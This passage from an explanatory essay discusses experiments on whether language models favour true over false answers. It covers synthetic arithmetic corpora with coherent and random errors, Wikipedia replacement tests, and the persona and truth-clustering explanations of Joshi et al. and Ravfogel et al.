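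It isn't clear why the share fell below 50%. The models may have favoured the false system, or they may have predicted the correct product less confidently. Even in the one-digit corpus, the correct answer was more likely than the rule's wrong answer. If the averages described a single problem, the correct answer would have about 43% of the probability, the rule's wrong answer a quarter and the other wrong answers a third. A model that had learned the selector perfectly would have given those other wrong answers no probability. So the low share comes largely from errors that the rule would not have produced for that problem, perhaps because the models had learned the multiplication or the table badly. Krestnikov can't check this because he saved only probability ratios and deleted the models. The random and one-digit corpora also contained different problems, so the models may have learned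 multiplication better from one than from the other.

The corpora with two and three digits give another reason to doubt that predictability is the only cause. The models had learned almost nothing about the three-digit trigger, so predictability alone would have given about the same share as in the random corpus, but the share was six points lower. The two corpora with shares above 50% drew their errors from the full list, while those with shares below 50% used only ten of them. The number of different errors may therefore explain part of the contrast between 54.9% and 43.4%. Among the corpora that used only ten errors, the share falls from about 49% to 43% as the trigger becomes learnable, and the correct answer never has an advantage.

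The design of the model may also matter. On problems outside the training text, the GPT-2 models with up to 202 million parameters all had shares below 50% against random errors. The GPT-2 model with 413 million parameters had a share of 51.2%, while a Qwen3 model of almost the same size had 56.8%.

### Frequency and Wikipedia text

Right and wrong answers are rarely equally common in real text, and a modest difference in frequency had a much larger effect than any Krestnikov found when the two were equally common. When 40% of the solutions in a corpus were correct and 60% followed a coherent false rule, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of problems. That rose to 85% with 30% correct solutions, the same proportion as in the earlier example of the tossed ball, and to 90% with 20%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

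Krestnikov also tried to reproduce the contrast between random and coherent errors in ordinary prose. He took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced the names, dates and numbers in half of the training text. In the random version, Paris might become Kumamoto in one paragraph and another city in the next. In the coherent version, one list of replacements applied everywhere, so France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. The models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in about 70% of cases after random replacement, but in only 46% to 49% after coherent replacement.

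In the first version he presented this as a successful transfer to real text, but he now draws no conclusion from the 70%. The random version typically replaced eight items per paragraph, each from a large pool, so a wrong paragraph could take very many forms. A model that only copied frequencies would have preferred the original almost every time. The coherent version is easier to interpret because each paragraph has only one false form. There, too, the models did not prefer the true text.

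Paragraphs with only one replaced item should have allowed a better test, since their possible errors can be listed. But the list had about 2,800 items, and even an 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct item a share of only 5.6%. Most human misconceptions would pose the same difficulty, because people can express one mistake in many ways.

### Comparing the corpora with human errors

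Comparing these errors with human misconceptions is an inference, because Krestnikov did not study human misconceptions. His coherent rules are most like the naive theories that the theory view describes, such as the impetus theory. Errors that depend on one visible digit are like knowledge elements with obvious triggers, such as "closer means stronger" in answers about hot summers. Errors are harder to predict when the trigger is complicated or hidden, as in the corpora with two or three digits. Random errors are most like slips and guesses.

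If the comparison holds, a predictor would give widely shared naive theories, and elements with obvious triggers, at least as much probability as their frequency in the text. It might shift some probability from slips and elements with unpredictable triggers to the truth. The theory view and the pieces view would then have similar consequences for a predictor whenever the triggers are visible in the text.

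The comparison fails partly because someone with a naive theory applies it to one question after another, whereas in Krestnikov's coherent corpus, whether one solution is right or wrong doesn't help predict whether the next one is. The corpus is therefore more like a set of answers from a population that switches unpredictably between a theory and the truth.

The errors in the multiplication experiment also depend on the correct answer, because a model must work out the correct product before adding the number that makes it wrong. Similarly, a child who adapts the scientific account of the earth into a belief that it is a hollow ball starts from the correct account. But belief in the fading force does not depend on Newton's laws, and people can hold it without having heard of them.

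The numbers in the table also serve no other purpose, whereas diSessa's p-prims work well in the situations where people normally use them. A predictor of human text would need to store p-prims even if nobody ever misapplied them.

Random errors are an equally poor model of noisy perception. Someone who misjudges the speeds in a collision usually comes close to the right answer, and shared expectations may push everyone's judgement in the same direction. Krestnikov's program instead picked from a list of possible errors.

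Human errors also have consequences in other areas, where they may conflict with something a person already knows. Krestnikov tried something comparable by adding steps that checked a coherent false rule against other kinds of mathematics. Pair accuracy then rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest models and from 51% to 60% in those with 86 million parameters. This suggests that models favor a false rule less when it conflicts with something outside its own domain. However, he didn't measure the probability share in this experiment, so the rise may partly come from models splitting probability between different wrong answers.

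The evidence comes from a preprint by one author, who also did the repetitions on a second corpus and with larger models. He has published his code and the results of individual runs, and he reports which claims failed. But changing the measure altered his main conclusions, and the new measure has weaknesses too. Almost all the text was synthetic mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer that a short procedure can produce. The largest models were still small by the standards of 2026. He trained those above a billion parameters only twice on each corpus, or once in one case, and for less than one full pass through the text.

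### Telling what kind of author is writing

Krestnikov's corpora contain no information about authors. An earlier explanation of why language models can distinguish true from false statements depends on such information, which is plentiful in ordinary text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models group the sources of their training text into "personas" by shared features such as a formal style. If some personas are usually right, a model can infer from the context which persona the author belongs to and continue accordingly.

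Part of their evidence comes from Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer falsely. After they trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions, the share of other questions it answered truthfully rose from 39% to 74%. The questions concerned unrelated facts, so Alpaca could hardly have learned these answers from the ones it was trained on. Training on ordinary question-and-answer collections did not have this effect.

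The improvement may be partly superficial. Joshi and colleagues note that many of these questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, a difference within the margin of error.

They tested the explanation more directly with artificial arithmetic. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, and several imaginary authors wrote equations. In one corpus, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. When an author who had been right about three operations used a fourth, the model predicted that the author would be right again. In another corpus, each author was right about some operations and wrong about others. With this corpus, the model did not make that prediction consistently, and it tended to predict errors even from the author who had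 been right most often.

The researchers could also read the true answer from the model's internal activity just before it answered, with at least 92% accuracy, and the false answer with at least 79%. Accuracy was far lower for answers to unrelated operations. This suggests that the model stored both systems, worked out both answers, and used the author as the selector between them.

The true and false meanings were equally easy to compute, so a model can learn to distinguish truthful authors even when true answers are no easier to compress than false ones. Joshi and colleagues left open whether true answers are simpler in real text. Krestnikov tested a version of that question, but only in settings with no authors to identify. For human misconceptions, the explanation works best with sources that are reliably right or wrong, such as textbooks or believers in a particular conspiracy theory.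 It would help much less with someone like diSessa's student J, whose explanation of the tossed ball changed during the interview.

### True statements near other true statements

In Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation, it is enough that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. The text doesn't need a recognisable style or a named author. This clustering was very weak in the news articles they examined, but their experiments show that a model can learn from text in which only 1% of the examples are false.

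Their small models learned this in two stages. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training text, and at that stage they predicted the correct fact even after a false statement. They began to separate true from false contexts only after about 7,500 batches, when their predictions became less confident after a falsehood. The mechanism compares the memorised fact with the one in the text. If the two match, parts of the signal cancel out, and a later step that rescales the total makes the next prediction more confident. The model therefore has to memorise the facts before it can separate true from false contexts.

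Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. The model completed factual statements about the languages people speak, after seeing either two true or two false statements of the same kind. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after false statements than after true ones, so it took 2.2 more bits to encode. This effect is much larger than the advantage of correct answers over random errors in Krestnikov's main corpus, where a share of 59% means that the correct answer took about half a bit less to encode than the listed errors taken together.

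The two figures come from very different models and tasks, so their ratio means little. Llama may also have copied the pattern of the preceding sentences without inferring that their author was unreliable. Still, two sentences of context changed the probability Llama assigned to a fact it had evidently learned.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that they chose false answers uniformly at random, while real falsehoods are more constrained. Human misconceptions may therefore provide better clues than these random errors did. For example, if someone writes that a ball thrown upward slows because the force of the throw wears off, that is some evidence of what they will say happens at the top, though the interviews about force suggest such evidence is often weak.
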